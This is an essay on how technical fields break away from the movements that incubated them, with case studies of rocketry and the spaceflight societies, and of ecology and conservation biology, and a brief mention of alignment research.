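# What happens when a technical field separates from the philosophical movement that incubated it

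## What it means for a field to separate from a movement

Spaceflight enthusiasts founded the American Interplanetary Society in New York in 1930, and in 1934 the club renamed itself the American Rocket Society. Its members felt the word "interplanetary" made potential recruits wary, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Space Clubs and Societies*. They went on building small liquid-fuel rockets.

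Several technical fields began like this, inside a movement with a view of what the world should become, and later distanced themselves from it. An *incubating movement* is a group united by such a view that gives a young field some of its ideas, people, money or name. The spaceflight clubs were one. Another was the Eugenics Education Society, which campaigned in London from 1907 for the improvement of human heredity. It was mainly a propaganda body, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, though early geneticists had close ties to it. A *technical field* is a body of people who work on a shared set of technical problems by methods that outsiders can check. A *separation* is the field's break with the movement, through new rules, a new name, new funders or new members. Individuals may keep the movement's beliefs for the rest of their careers, because the break concerns what the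 field does and professes as a body.

Rocketry, ecology, human genetics, cybernetics, nanotechnology and longevity science have all gone through some version of this separation. It is still unfinished in *alignment research*, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, which is the core of the wider field of AI safety. Alignment research grew up among three overlapping movements. *Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and human intelligence. The *rationalist community* is the network around the website LessWrong, whose members care about clear reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. *Effective altruism* (EA) uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good.

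### Four ways of leaving, and one way of staying

A field can separate from a movement by adopting a rule against advocacy. *ESA's Third Decade* (Miyanishi, 2014) recounts that the Ecological Society of America voted in 1945 to bar its preservation committee from direct action to influence legislation. Calling this "expelling" the advocates is slightly imprecise, because such a rule restricts conduct without revoking membership, and the advocates may stay or leave.

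Taking a new name is easier, and on its own it is weaker evidence of separation. It can also take a long time. The journal *Annals of Eugenics*, which dated from 1925, became *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954 (Obasogie, 2011, *Annals of Human Genetics Does A Little “House Cleaning.” Sort Of*). But the geneticist Lionel Penrose did not persuade University College London to remove the word "eugenics" from his job title and the name of his laboratory until 1963 (Cain, *Lionel Penrose on Eugenics and anti-Eugenics at UCL*). It is therefore hard to give a single date for the break between genetics and eugenics.

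Sometimes a funder redefines a field without anyone in it deciding to leave the movement. When the US government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology around 2001, its budget office had to decide which programmes counted. It defined the field by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a definition that appears in the National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The fuller federal definition in the National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) also includes novel properties that come from small size and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. Neither definition excludes the idea that had made the word famous, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build things atom by atom. But a size range also includes a great deal of chemistry and materials science that had no connection with Drexler. The Foresight Institute, which promotes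 Drexler's vision and so has a stake in the matter, reports that the large majority of the federal money went to other work.

Finally, a larger discipline can absorb the field. In 1963 the American Rocket Society and the Institute of the Aerospace Sciences became a single society with 36,000 members, called the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The two societies also combined their research journals, the AIP (American Institute of Physics) reported at the time. The new institute's first president had been president of the Rocket Society the year before, so it is not obvious which society absorbed the other. But the society that had begun as a club for interplanetary travel no longer existed separately. It had first moved away from its origins 29 years earlier, when it changed its name.

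Some fields do not separate from the movement that incubated them. In *What is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) included a moral position in the principles of the new discipline, writing that ethical norms "are a genuine part of conservation biology". Soulé compared the field's relation to biology with that of surgery to physiology. Its practitioners often have to act before they know all the facts, and they need some account of what they are acting for. One of Soulé's postulates is that the diversity of organisms is good, which Soulé conceded nobody can test or prove. Many people still compare conservation biology with medicine because both rest on ethical foundations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology*.

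Even so, Soulé wrote that conservation should stay politically separate from the animal welfare movement, because conservation's purpose is to protect populations and natural processes, not the welfare of individual animals. His article is an example of a field keeping one movement's values while distancing itself from another.

### Boundary-work

Sociologists call this drawing of lines *boundary-work*. Thomas Gieryn used the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Philosophers had long looked for a property that distinguishes science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if observation could in principle refute it. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line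 in practice and what they gain by it.

The word "selected" matters because scientists' interests guide which true description of science they give. Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for research. Tyndall faced two obstacles, the authority of the Church and the prestige of practical engineers. He described science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like the *Iliad*, when contrasting it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of lying. Science really is both empirical and theoretical, both pure and applied, and these tensions give scientists several true descriptions to choose from.

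Two of the three goals Gieryn finds behind boundary-work are expanding into territory that others claim, as Tyndall did, and protecting scientists' autonomy. A US National Academy of Sciences panel defended that autonomy in 1982, when it opposed government controls on scientific communication, which officials feared was helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from technology to argue against the controls, but linked the two when it reminded legislators how research was useful.

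The remaining goal, monopoly over professional authority and resources, comes closest to a field's break with a movement, and Gieryn illustrates it with phrenology. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's mental character from the shape of the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh their leading advocate, George Combe, also used the doctrine to promote prison reform and what he took to be a truer Christianity. The city's anatomists and their allies charged that these religious and political ambitions corrupted the phrenologists' judgement, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they bypassed experts by appealing to popular opinion. Combe failed to get a university chair and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. But physiological psychology took over selected ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall,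 so what happens to a movement's ideas is worth tracing separately from what happens to its people.

Gieryn is more convincing about what scientists stood to gain from a boundary than about whether the boundary got it for them. He writes that Tyndall's campaign "seems to have improved the fortunes of science", and points to British public spending on civil research, which had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of civil expenditure, by 1914, but that was two decades after Tyndall's death. Gieryn also records in a footnote that, within months of the 1982 report, the Reagan administration was reviewing ways to control the publication of sensitive papers anyway.

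### Why some movements inside science succeed

Boundary-work describes how people talk. The standard account of the organisation behind that talk is Frickel and Gross's *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They study organised, collective attempts to pursue a research programme that other scientists or intellectuals resist. Such a movement has a more or less coherent programme, lasts for a limited time, and is political in the sense that it aims to change who gets power, attention and money within a field. An incubating movement, by contrast, aims to change the world and may care about a discipline only as a means. A young field can be a movement in Frickel and Gross's sense while it is part of an incubating one.

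Their theory comes down to four propositions, which Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, sets out in an interview with Frickel:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the central tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as research funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
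3. It is more likely to succeed the more it has access to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits. Laboratories, conferences and university departments are examples.
4. Its success depends on whether members frame its ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people already in the field.

Frickel put the upshot bluntly to Muehlhauser. New ideas are necessary, but the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances.

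Frickel and Gross's propositions suggest when a field would benefit from breaking with its parent movement, although they were not writing about such breaks. While universities and governments offer nothing, an enthusiasts' club may be the field's only source of money and recruits. Once someone else offers grants and jobs, the club's resources matter less, and its language may start to hurt the field, because the people whose support the field now needs do not share the club's concerns. The renaming of 1934 fits the part about language well but the part about money badly, since no rich new patron had appeared. The historian Frank Winter records in *Prelude to the Space Age* (1983) that the society's liquid assets at about this time were $15.37.

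*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, objects that the theory lists favourable conditions but does little to explain how they produce their effects in a particular case. It adds that "general theory" is too grand a title for a set of generalisations. The criticism seems right, so the four propositions can't be used to predict how a given break will turn out, though they are still a decent guide to which conditions to examine.

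### What changes, and how anyone could tell

People who argue for or against a separation usually have one of four outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | Meaning | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | The questions a field treats as worth working on | Topics that appear in, or vanish from, its journals, meetings and grant programmes |
| Recruitment | Who enters the field, by what route and for what reasons | Membership lists; newcomers' training and earlier jobs; their own accounts of why they came |
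| Credibility | The trust the field has from other scientists, funders, governments and the public | University posts, grants, official advisory work, admission to established scientific bodies |
| Ambition | The size of the goal the field openly pursues | Aims in constitutions, charters and funding proposals, and whether money and staff go to them |

Recruitment is the easiest part of the separation to document. Hugh Franklin Pierce, who built the Interplanetary Society's first rocket, sold subway tickets for a living and had not finished his Navy machinist course. A later membership list made up mostly of engineers with degrees would show a change in who joined.

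Credibility is harder to judge because it depends on the audience. Combe had a popular reputation as a scientist while Edinburgh's intellectual elite held phrenology in contempt. Gieryn's later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science* places the real test of scientific authority outside the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. A field can gain credibility with one of these audiences and lose it with another, so evidence of a rise in credibility has to be specific to an audience.

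Ambition is hard to judge because a field can stop stating a goal openly and still hold it. When Edward Pendray of the Interplanetary Society showed the society's first rocket to an audience in February 1932, he called it "a start in the direction of interplanetary flight". Two years later the society dropped that goal from its name. We can only tell whether the members had also given it up by looking at what they built and wrote afterwards.

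### Two cautions

A movement may have contributed less to a field than its members say. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on a paper by Frickel and Gross, summarises their point that telling a story about its own origins is part of how a movement wins legitimacy. Such stories can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In May 1931 Pendray told the Interplanetary Society's readers that nobody had yet flown a liquid-fuel rocket successfully. Winter relates that Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had refused to join the society, had been flying them since 1926 and wrote in to correct the mistake. A history of rocketry that relied on the society's early bulletins would have left out the first person to fly one. It is just as easy to underestimate a movement's contribution, because a field that has broken away has its own reasons to play down what it owes.

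The other caution is that a break may not have caused the changes that followed it. The club that changed its name in 1934 was part of an institute with 36,000 members by 1963, but the world war, the ballistic missile and the race to the Moon that came in between explain this far better than the new name does. To attribute a change to a break, one would want to know whether the change had already begun, what else happened at the time, and how a similar field that stayed with its movement fared. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies of single movements do not produce general knowledge, and that the subject needed explicit comparison. He and Gross had included failed movements among their examples for a similar reason. Six historical cases allow some comparison, but the sample is lopsided because all six fields lasted long enough for someone to write their history. A field that broke with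 its movement and then died out would be much harder to find.

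## Rocketry and the spaceflight enthusiasts

Three men worked out, more or less separately, that a rocket could leave the Earth. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial Russian schoolteacher, published the mathematics of liquid-fuel spaceflight in 1903. In 1919 Robert Goddard described a rocket flight to the Moon. In 1923 Hermann Oberth showed that liquid fuels hold far more energy than gunpowder, enough in principle to take people to another planet.

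None of the three much wanted to run an organisation, so other enthusiasts did. Germans founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR, "Society for Space Travel") in 1927, and from 1930 its members fired small rockets at a site in Berlin they called the Raketenflugplatz, or "rocket airfield". Winter's *Prelude to the Space Age* credits the German, American and Russian groups with the first static test stands, which hold an engine down while it fires to measure its thrust. The Depression helped the Germans because it left them plenty of skilled technicians who were out of work.

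Nine of the twelve people who founded the American Interplanetary Society in a New York apartment wrote science fiction or worked with the pulp publisher Hugo Gernsback. They were good at publicity. In January 1931 about 2,000 people came to a museum for a lecture on space travel and a German film about a trip to the Moon, and the society had to run the programme twice. The society started building rockets after Edward Pendray visited the Raketenflugplatz that spring and brought home what the Germans had learned. Its first rocket cost $49.40, used a cocktail shaker as a cooling jacket, and never flew. The second rose about 250 feet in May 1933 before its oxygen tank burst.

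Some physicists subscribed to the society's bulletin, but few would support spaceflight in public, for fear of looking like cranks.

### Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky

Many popular accounts trace the Soviet space programme to the ideas of Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian philosopher. Fedorov taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. People would have to go into space to gather the scattered particles of the dead, and the resurrected would need other worlds to live on. Since about 1970 Russian writers have called this outlook and others like it "Russian cosmism". Smithsonian Magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here* gives the usual story, in which the young Tsiolkovsky met Fedorov in Moscow and was profoundly affected.

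The historian Asif Siddiqi (2016) points out in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* that Tsiolkovsky "met" Fedorov at a library in the autobiography printed in 1939, but only "noticed" him in the handwritten original. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with giving him the idea of using rockets for space travel. Fedorov published nothing in his lifetime, and his disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of his work, which they gave away.

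Tsiolkovsky had a mystical philosophy of his own. He believed that atoms were alive and that humans would evolve into a kind of immortal radiation, and he wanted "defective" people and animals to stop breeding. But Siddiqi finds no sign that the engineers who built Soviet rockets had read any of this. Sergei Korolev, who led the design of Sputnik, and the engine designer Valentin Glushko had read Yakov Perelman, a popular science writer.

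Siddiqi has also given cosmism more credit, telling Atlas Obscura that Fedorov's ideas were in some ways deeply embedded in Tsiolkovsky's technical writings and that cosmism was therefore an important part of the explanation. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 chapter. The documents support only the narrower claim that the two men had similar ideas and that Tsiolkovsky probably knew of Fedorov's at some point. Nobody has shown that Tsiolkovsky got the idea of spaceflight from Fedorov.

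### From "interplanetary" to "rocket" to "jet"

By early 1934 the American society was nearly broke and looking for patrons. In February Pendray submitted a five-year, $100,000 plan for rockets to study the weather and the upper atmosphere, which he hoped the Smithsonian Institution and the US Weather Bureau would help sponsor. Alexander Klemin, a professor of aeronautics at New York University, told him it was far too general, and the plan came to nothing. On 6 April the members voted to rename the society the American Rocket Society. They felt that many people were "repelled by the present name", but insisted they had not given up the interplanetary idea. Winter does not connect the plan with the vote, but the timing suggests that members may have had patrons in mind as well as the wary recruits whom the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission mentions.

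Whatever its members intended by the new name, the society said little about interplanetary flight after adopting it. Its last liquid-fuel launch, in September 1934, reached 382 feet, and members then turned to testing engines on the ground. The main reason for this change was a lack of money for flights, not the new name.

The society did its best work on the test stand. James Wyld, who had studied physics at Princeton, built an engine cooled by its own fuel, which ran through a jacket around the combustion chamber before it burned. Earlier engines had tended to burn through, but in December 1938 Wyld's fired for about 13.5 seconds and was almost cool to the touch afterwards. Wyld had become interested in rocketry through a book on space travel by David Lasser, the society's first president, so the idea of spaceflight was still attracting recruits after the society had stopped advertising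 it.

Respectable engineers had also begun to take notice. Klemin and the secretary of the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences watched a test in October 1935, and both joined the Rocket Society. A flying fragment broke a bystander's elbow that day, which the society's journal did not report. In 1963 the society, which by then had more than 20,000 members, merged with the institute, which had since been renamed. The AIP described the merged institute as "a single, integrated body representing the aerospace profession".

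"Rocket" was an embarrassing word too. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a group led by the graduate student Frank Malina had been testing rocket motors since 1936, with high-altitude research and eventually spaceflight in mind. In 1938 the Army Air Corps became interested in rockets that could help heavily loaded aircraft take off, and Malina wrote a report on the subject, which he called "jet propulsion", for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. In a 1969 memoir, he recalled that he and his professor, Theodore von Kármán, dropped the word "rocket" because of its poor reputation in scientific circles, and that the Air Corps had already done the same. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* also says that one did not use the word with funding agencies.

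The Academy gave the group $1,000. An engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had taken on windshield icing, was happy to leave von Kármán what he called the Buck Rogers job, after the comic-strip spaceman. When the group asked for $100,000 to continue its work, it got $10,000, and an officer asked von Kármán whether he honestly thought the Air Corps should spend that much on rockets.

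The Air Corps project used "jet" in its title in 1939 as a euphemism for "rocket", and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) took the word from there. Caltech dates the laboratory's name to 1943, while Malina dates its first use to 1944. By 1944, according to JPL's *Dr. Theodore von Kármán*, the Army was paying Caltech for weapons to match the German rockets, and there was little need to avoid the word "rocket" any longer.

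### What the armies paid for

The German Army wanted rockets as weapons and had no interest in other planets. Colonel Karl Becker of its weapons office wanted to develop, in secret, a liquid-fuel rocket that could carry more than any artillery shell, farther than any gun could fire. In spring 1932 he and two of his officers visited the Raketenflugplatz in civilian clothes. They wanted measurements of thrust over time and fuel consumption, and one of the officers, Walter Dornberger, later wrote that they cared nothing about trajectories to Venus. The club did not have the instruments to take those measurements.

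At a demonstration that August, the club's rocket climbed about 100 feet, swerved and crashed in a forest. The Army was still willing to pay for serious work, but only in secret and at its own proving ground. Rudolf Nebel, who ran the Raketenflugplatz, refused those terms, but Wernher von Braun, aged twenty, accepted them and got a doctorate at the Army's expense.

Winter names six other VfR members, including Oberth, who followed von Braun into the Army's programme, most after the society had dissolved. The programme produced the V-2, which weighed nearly 13 tonnes and had a range of about 320 kilometres. Concentration camp prisoners built the rocket, and Germany fired it at London and Antwerp. Some of the club's enthusiasm remained, and an illustrator painted the heroine of the old Moon film on the side of an experimental V-2.

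Military funding changed the propellants that rocket researchers in California used. Experimenters had favoured liquid oxygen, which performs very well but has to be kept extremely cold. The Air Corps did not want to transport or store it, so Malina's group, whose research was meant to help heavy aircraft take off, had to find liquids that were easier to store. They tried nitric acid with gasoline, which burned so unevenly that some motors exploded. In February 1942 a Navy chemical engineer mentioned to Malina that aniline catches fire on contact with nitric acid. Malina replaced the gasoline with aniline, and the engine worked. The group's patent also listed hydrazine burned with nitrogen dioxide, which Malina identifies as the basic combination later used in the engines of Apollo's service module and lunar module.

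The American Rocket Society's membership began to change before the war. The first members were writers, but engineers outnumbered them by the late 1930s, when there were still no military contracts to attract anyone. The war then increased the scale of the work. A few days after Pearl Harbor, Wyld and three other members founded Reaction Motors to sell his engine to the military. The Navy soon gave it a contract, and the company's later engines powered the Bell X-1, the first aircraft to break the sound barrier. The society grew from perhaps 400 members in 1940 to about 20,000 by the merger.

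Some early members did not fit the new image. Jack Parsons, who worked on the Caltech group's propellants, was never a student at Caltech. According to the Linda Hall Library, JPL's publicity staff cropped him out of a well-known photograph of the team beside a rocket-assisted aircraft.

### Did the enthusiasts steer the generals?

In *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), the sociologist William Bainbridge argued that spaceflight enthusiasts had used the military to pursue their own goal. In his view, spaceflight had no compelling military, commercial or scientific justification at the start, but a small social movement wanted it, and von Braun in Germany and Korolev in Russia achieved it by persuading their governments to build big rockets as weapons. "Not the public will, but private fanaticism drove men to the Moon," he wrote. In *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), he called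 this use of weapons programs the movement's "military detour".

Winter thinks this is only partly right. His best objection is that the Army took up rocketry before its officers first visited the VfR. Becker ordered a study of liquid-fuel rockets in 1929, and the Army approved a rocket budget worth about $50,000 a year in December 1930, more than a year before that visit. Winter also finds no evidence that von Braun and his friends planned to manipulate the Army, and notes that some VfR members cared more about engines than about space. Sometimes the Army put pressure on the rocket builders. Dornberger remembered Army chiefs refusing money for anything except rockets that could carry large loads a long way. In the Soviet Union, too, the Army's leaders directed and paid for rocket work for their own purposes, and Korolev advised Perelman to write less about the Moon.

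Other historians have also emphasized factors outside the spaceflight movement. Michael Neufeld stressed the technical needs of the German military, and Walter McDougall stressed the technocratic values of the Soviet state. Bainbridge replied that they were writing about later phases and that the movement was crucial at the very beginning. He allowed that how long its influence lasted was debatable.

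That claim is smaller than the original and much easier to defend. Becker could study liquid-fuel rockets in 1929 because Oberth and the societies had made people think about them, and von Braun learned his trade in a space club. It is harder to show that the enthusiasts steered the Army. Both wanted a large liquid-fuel rocket, so we can't tell who was using whom from the fact that the enthusiasts got one. To settle the question, we would need a case where the two wanted different machines and the Army built the one the enthusiasts wanted.

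The record is also biased, because the German enthusiasts Willy Ley and von Braun wrote some of the most influential early histories of rocketry. Siddiqi (2006), in *American Space History*, observes that Ley made noble visionaries the main actors. Von Braun's version centred on his own V-2 team and marginalised the Caltech group and the American Rocket Society.

### Why people reached the Moon and did not settle there

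Soldiers and enthusiasts wanted much of the same technology, which also explains why the original ambition survived the break, when in some other fields it shrank. A rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent can, with modest changes, put a satellite into orbit, so engineers could keep quiet about other planets for twenty years and still end up with most of the equipment for getting there. The rocket societies had never persuaded governments to support spaceflight, which officials tended to find fantastic or irrelevant. According to the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*, that changed only when rockets became tied to military need and to political competition between countries. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States wanted a contest it could win, and in 1969 it landed people on the Moon.

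Space settlement had no such patron. Satellites pay for themselves by carrying information, and space probes and telescopes serve science, but none of these requires people to live beyond Earth. Bainbridge found it very hard to think of a case in which Earth would gain from importing raw materials from beyond the Moon. A US national commission declared in 1986 that the solar system was humanity's future home, but Bainbridge conceded that governments, business and the public had not adopted that goal. In surveys, the share of Americans who wanted to spend more on space rose only from 7.8% in 1973 to 10.8% in 1998.

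The goal of living on more than one planet has lasted better as a reason for spaceflight than as a programme. In a collection NASA published in 2006, the historian Roger Launius counted five rationales for spaceflight over the previous half-century, including national prestige, military use and human survival, and argued that some of them rest on a wish to achieve this goal.

As of 2026, nobody has settled another world. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but in rotating crews that return to Earth. The best-funded advocate of settlement is now a company, SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002 to put a city on Mars. Its income comes largely from launching satellites and selling internet access through them, so once again customers who mostly don't care about other planets are paying for the rockets.

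## Ecology and conservation biology: one science, two answers to advocacy

The American Interplanetary Society dropped its name in 1934 but never told its members what they could campaign for. The Ecological Society of America (ESA) kept its name but voted in 1945 to stop its committee from lobbying for wild land. In 1985 Michael Soulé set out the principles of conservation biology, a new discipline that drew heavily on ecology and whose stated purpose was to protect nature. The two fields have existed side by side since, so we can compare a science that limited advocacy with a close relative that did not.

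The movement to preserve wild land did not incubate ecology in quite the way that spaceflight clubs incubated rocketry, because ecologists already had university posts and their own methods. Ecologists and preservationists shared an interest in the same places.

### Shelford's committee

In 1917, the ESA set up a Committee for the Preservation of Natural Conditions for Ecological Study, chaired by Victor Shelford of the University of Illinois, the society's first president. Farming and logging were destroying the undisturbed places where ecologists could study how plants and animals live together. In 1926, Shelford edited *The Naturalist's Guide to the Americas*, a preliminary inventory of natural areas that identified which ones needed protection. This account comes mainly from *History of the Ecologists' Union* (1978) by Dexter, who took part in the later events and was on Shelford's side.

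The committee's clearest victory came in 1925, when the US government made Glacier Bay in Alaska a national monument. Ecologists were already using the bay to study how plants colonise ground exposed by a retreating glacier. Few of the committee's other campaigns concerned places where ecologists were working.

Shelford and a fellow ecologist, Charles C. Adams, wanted the government to protect landscapes together with all their original wildlife, including predators. According to *The American Society for Mammalogy, the Ecological Society of America, and the Politics of Preservation*, members argued from the 1920s to the early 1940s about how hard a scientific society should press for such protection.

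By 1943 some ESA members thought the society should limit itself to research and only advise on preservation. Shelford sent out a questionnaire, and the vast majority of respondents wanted the society to keep working to save natural areas. Members debated this at length in Cleveland in the autumn of 1944. Late in 1945 they voted by post on a new by-law. It let the committee inform and advise people seeking legislation, but the committee "shall not have authority to take direct action designed to influence legislation". The by-law passed by 213 votes to 115, as Miyanishi records.

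It is unclear how Shelford's majority became a minority of 35% in about two years. Dexter gives no figures for the questionnaire. The society had about 700 members, so fewer than half voted in the ballot, and those who had answered Shelford may have been a different, keener group. Some members may also have answered both times without changing their minds, because they wanted natural areas saved but did not want a scientific society to lobby for them.

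The chairmen of the society's two preservation committees, one for the United States and one for Canada, resigned and recommended that the society discontinue both committees. The chairman of a related committee that advised on which areas to save also resigned. Shelford was convinced that professional ecologists should still do the practical work of preservation, and in March 1946 he and others formed the Ecologists' Union in St. Louis.

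The parting was friendly. The ESA promised the union its "fullest cooperation", some of the union's officers kept serving on an ESA committee, and the two bodies met together every year. But the union had little money. It created a class of member who paid no dues and gave only "moral support", which Dexter, its secretary for three years, remembered as a burden. Another officer, Richard Pough, asked the American Museum of Natural History for funds but got none. In September 1950, after a joint session with the ESA in Columbus, Ohio, the union reorganised and became The Nature Conservancy.

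### Why the ecologists stopped lobbying

In 1955 the ESA extended the restriction from one committee to the whole society. It revised its constitution to state that lobbying was not among its objectives and that no official group within it should lobby. Miyanishi (2014), in *ESA's Fourth Decade*, suggests two possible motives: the tax rules for non-profit organisations and a wish to protect the society's scientific credibility. The society's *Bulletin* did not discuss the question, and Miyanishi leaves it open.

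The tax explanation is plausible because, since 1934, US law had denied tax-deductible donations to charities that devoted a substantial part of their activities to influencing legislation. The 1955 wording seems written with such a law in mind. But the law was nine years old when members began to object to the committee's work, and the objection Dexter reports was about the society's purpose. That is closer to the credibility explanation but not identical, since a member could think that a scientific society should stick to research without fearing for anyone's reputation.

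Two other circumstances made the vote easier. The committee was supposed to save places for study but was mostly campaigning for places that few ecologists studied, which had weakened its scientific case. Adams was also organising a national council of conservation groups that was ready to take over the political work, so ecologists who disliked lobbying could assume that others would do it. The ESA joined the council as a contributing member.

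The ban on lobbying had no visible effect on recruitment, and nothing in the membership figures suggests that many people left because of it. Membership stayed at around 700 from 1942 to 1947, passed 1,000 in 1952 and reached 1,248 by the end of 1955. *ESA's Fifth Decade* (Miyanishi 2015) attributes the growth to a membership committee appointed in 1948, which by the 1950s was scanning more than 40 journals for names and mailing 5,000 invitations a year. By 1965 the society had over 3,000 members.

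The society remained involved in public affairs. In 1951, during the Korean War, it was asked to define its field in a way that would establish its "military essentiality". A committee replied with a list of services ecologists could offer, including camouflage and managing crops in occupied territory. In 1954 the society set up a committee on the effects of radioactivity on natural populations. The rule stopped ecologists from pressing the government for laws, but like the rocket builders, they could still use their skills in government work.

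The advocates did well too. By 2015 The Nature Conservancy was the largest and richest environmental organisation in the world, according to *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. What Shelford's committee would have achieved inside the ESA can't be known, but a society of 700 academics seems very unlikely to have become a landowner on that scale. In this case, separation let the movement pursue larger ambitions outside the science, in an organisation that could raise money for them.

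### A discipline with a purpose

Soulé, a population biologist, had studied under Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, and had spent a lot of time with the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. He told Hari Sridhar in a 2019 interview that the name "conservation biology" came to him in the shower (Sridhar 2021, *Revisiting Soule 1985*).

Soulé called a field that cannot wait for all the facts a "crisis discipline", and his best example comes from western New Guinea. Logging and resettlement were moving so fast there that the Indonesian government hurriedly drew up a system of national parks, though no biologist had ever visited two of the largest proposed areas. Biologists thought these areas probably held species found nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed it. By then, development around the parks had ruled out all but minor changes to their boundaries, so if the government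 had waited for the survey, it would have had much less left to protect.

Soulé compared conservation biology with cancer biology. Both take their methods from many other disciplines, and in both the line between pure and applied research is artificial. Both also depend on the social sciences. Someone planning a national park, for example, has to consider the people who live there and the logging income they would lose. The comparison is a good one. In 2019 Soulé could not remember exactly why he had chosen cancer biology, but he thought it was because both names begin with C.

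He then set out two lists of postulates. The functional ones are working assumptions about how nature behaves, based partly on evidence and partly on theory and intuition:

1. Many species that live together have evolved together. They depend on one another, so the loss of a large predator, or of a plant on which many animals feed, can lead to further extinctions.
2. Ecological processes break down below a certain size. A single fire or epidemic can destroy every patch of a habitat in a small reserve but rarely does so in a large one.
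3. Chance dominates in small populations. Below about 10 to 30 individuals, the risk of dying out through random births and deaths rises steeply. Inbreeding does chronic damage at effective sizes (roughly, the number of individuals that breed) below 50 to 100.
4. Nature reserves cannot keep large, rare animals going unaided. New arrivals seldom reach them from outside, and they are too small for new species to evolve there, so managers have to move animals between reserves.

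Soulé's normative postulates are statements of value. The first three are that the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity, and evolution are good. The fourth, which he regarded as the most fundamental, is that living diversity has intrinsic value, regardless of its use to anyone. He objected to untimely extinction but not to extinction as such, since in nature new species make up for lost ones. He believed that people had caused nearly all the recent extinctions of vertebrates.

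Because Soulé lists functional and normative postulates separately, a reader who rejects his values can still use his population genetics. Evidence can overturn the functional postulates but not the normative ones. A biologist can test the figure of 50 to 100 without first deciding whether extinction matters. Soulé accepted that even if someone proved that losing species turns land into desert, it would not follow that deserts are bad.

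The values did affect which technical questions biologists asked. Zoos wanted to know how many animals they would need to keep 90% of a species' genetic variation for 200 years, and Soulé and his colleagues worked out the answer for different founding groups and generation lengths. Others were developing population viability analysis, which estimates how large a population must be to survive long term, and the US Forest Service was already beginning to use it in planning. An ecologist with no interest in saving species would have had little reason to do either calculation.

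Soulé also did boundary-work, distinguishing the new field from forestry and fisheries science, which mostly manage a few valuable species for economic ends, and assuring readers that "holism is not mysticism".

Other writers made a stronger claim than his. Jay Odenbaugh, a philosopher, quotes Naess as saying that conservation biology takes the value of diversity as an axiom, just as AIDS and cancer research take their own values as axioms. Odenbaugh also quotes two authors who argued in 1996 that advocacy for biodiversity is part of the field's scientific practice. One can accept Naess's axiom and still think that a research paper is the wrong place for advocacy, just as one can expect a cancer biologist to want patients to live but not to campaign for a particular drug in the results section of a trial. Conservation biologists have been arguing about where advocacy belongs ever since.

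### How the two fields drifted apart

The new field grew quickly. The Society for Conservation Biology (SCB) has had thousands of members, and by one count at least 24 journals now deal largely with the subject. Its early research relied on ecology, as Soulé had intended. *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading* (Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2020) examined whether it still does by analysing the full text of 32,104 articles published in 16 leading journals between 2000 and 2014. Slightly more than half came from ecology journals.

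Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of an article belongs to each. The researchers did not specify the topics in advance, but they did have to choose how many there would be. They tried numbers from 5 to 300, found that 50 gave the most coherent results, and named each topic by looking at its most typical words. They then tracked the ten topics most characteristic of ecology journals and the ten most characteristic of conservation journals over the fifteen years.

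Ecology changed little, while conservation biology changed a lot, mainly because research on human behaviour, society and policy grew after 2005. The number of conservation articles with some typically ecological content rose until 2005, then fell back by 2014 to its level of a decade earlier, even though the field as a whole had grown. If these articles had kept their earlier share, the conservation journals would have published about 1,200 more of them. Of the ten ecological topics, only community ecology and the study of food chains kept pace with the field's growth. Among references to other articles in the collection, 23.3% of those in ecology papers were to conservation papers, but only 13.3% of those in conservation papers were to ecology papers.

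Hintzen and colleagues think that ecological theory has disappointed conservationists. For example, the species–area relationship, the regular pattern in which larger areas contain more species, turned out to be poor at predicting how many species will die out when a forest shrinks, although it looks ideal for this. Theories of food webs need data that are very hard to collect. Conservationists also found that their projects succeeded or failed for social, economic and political reasons.

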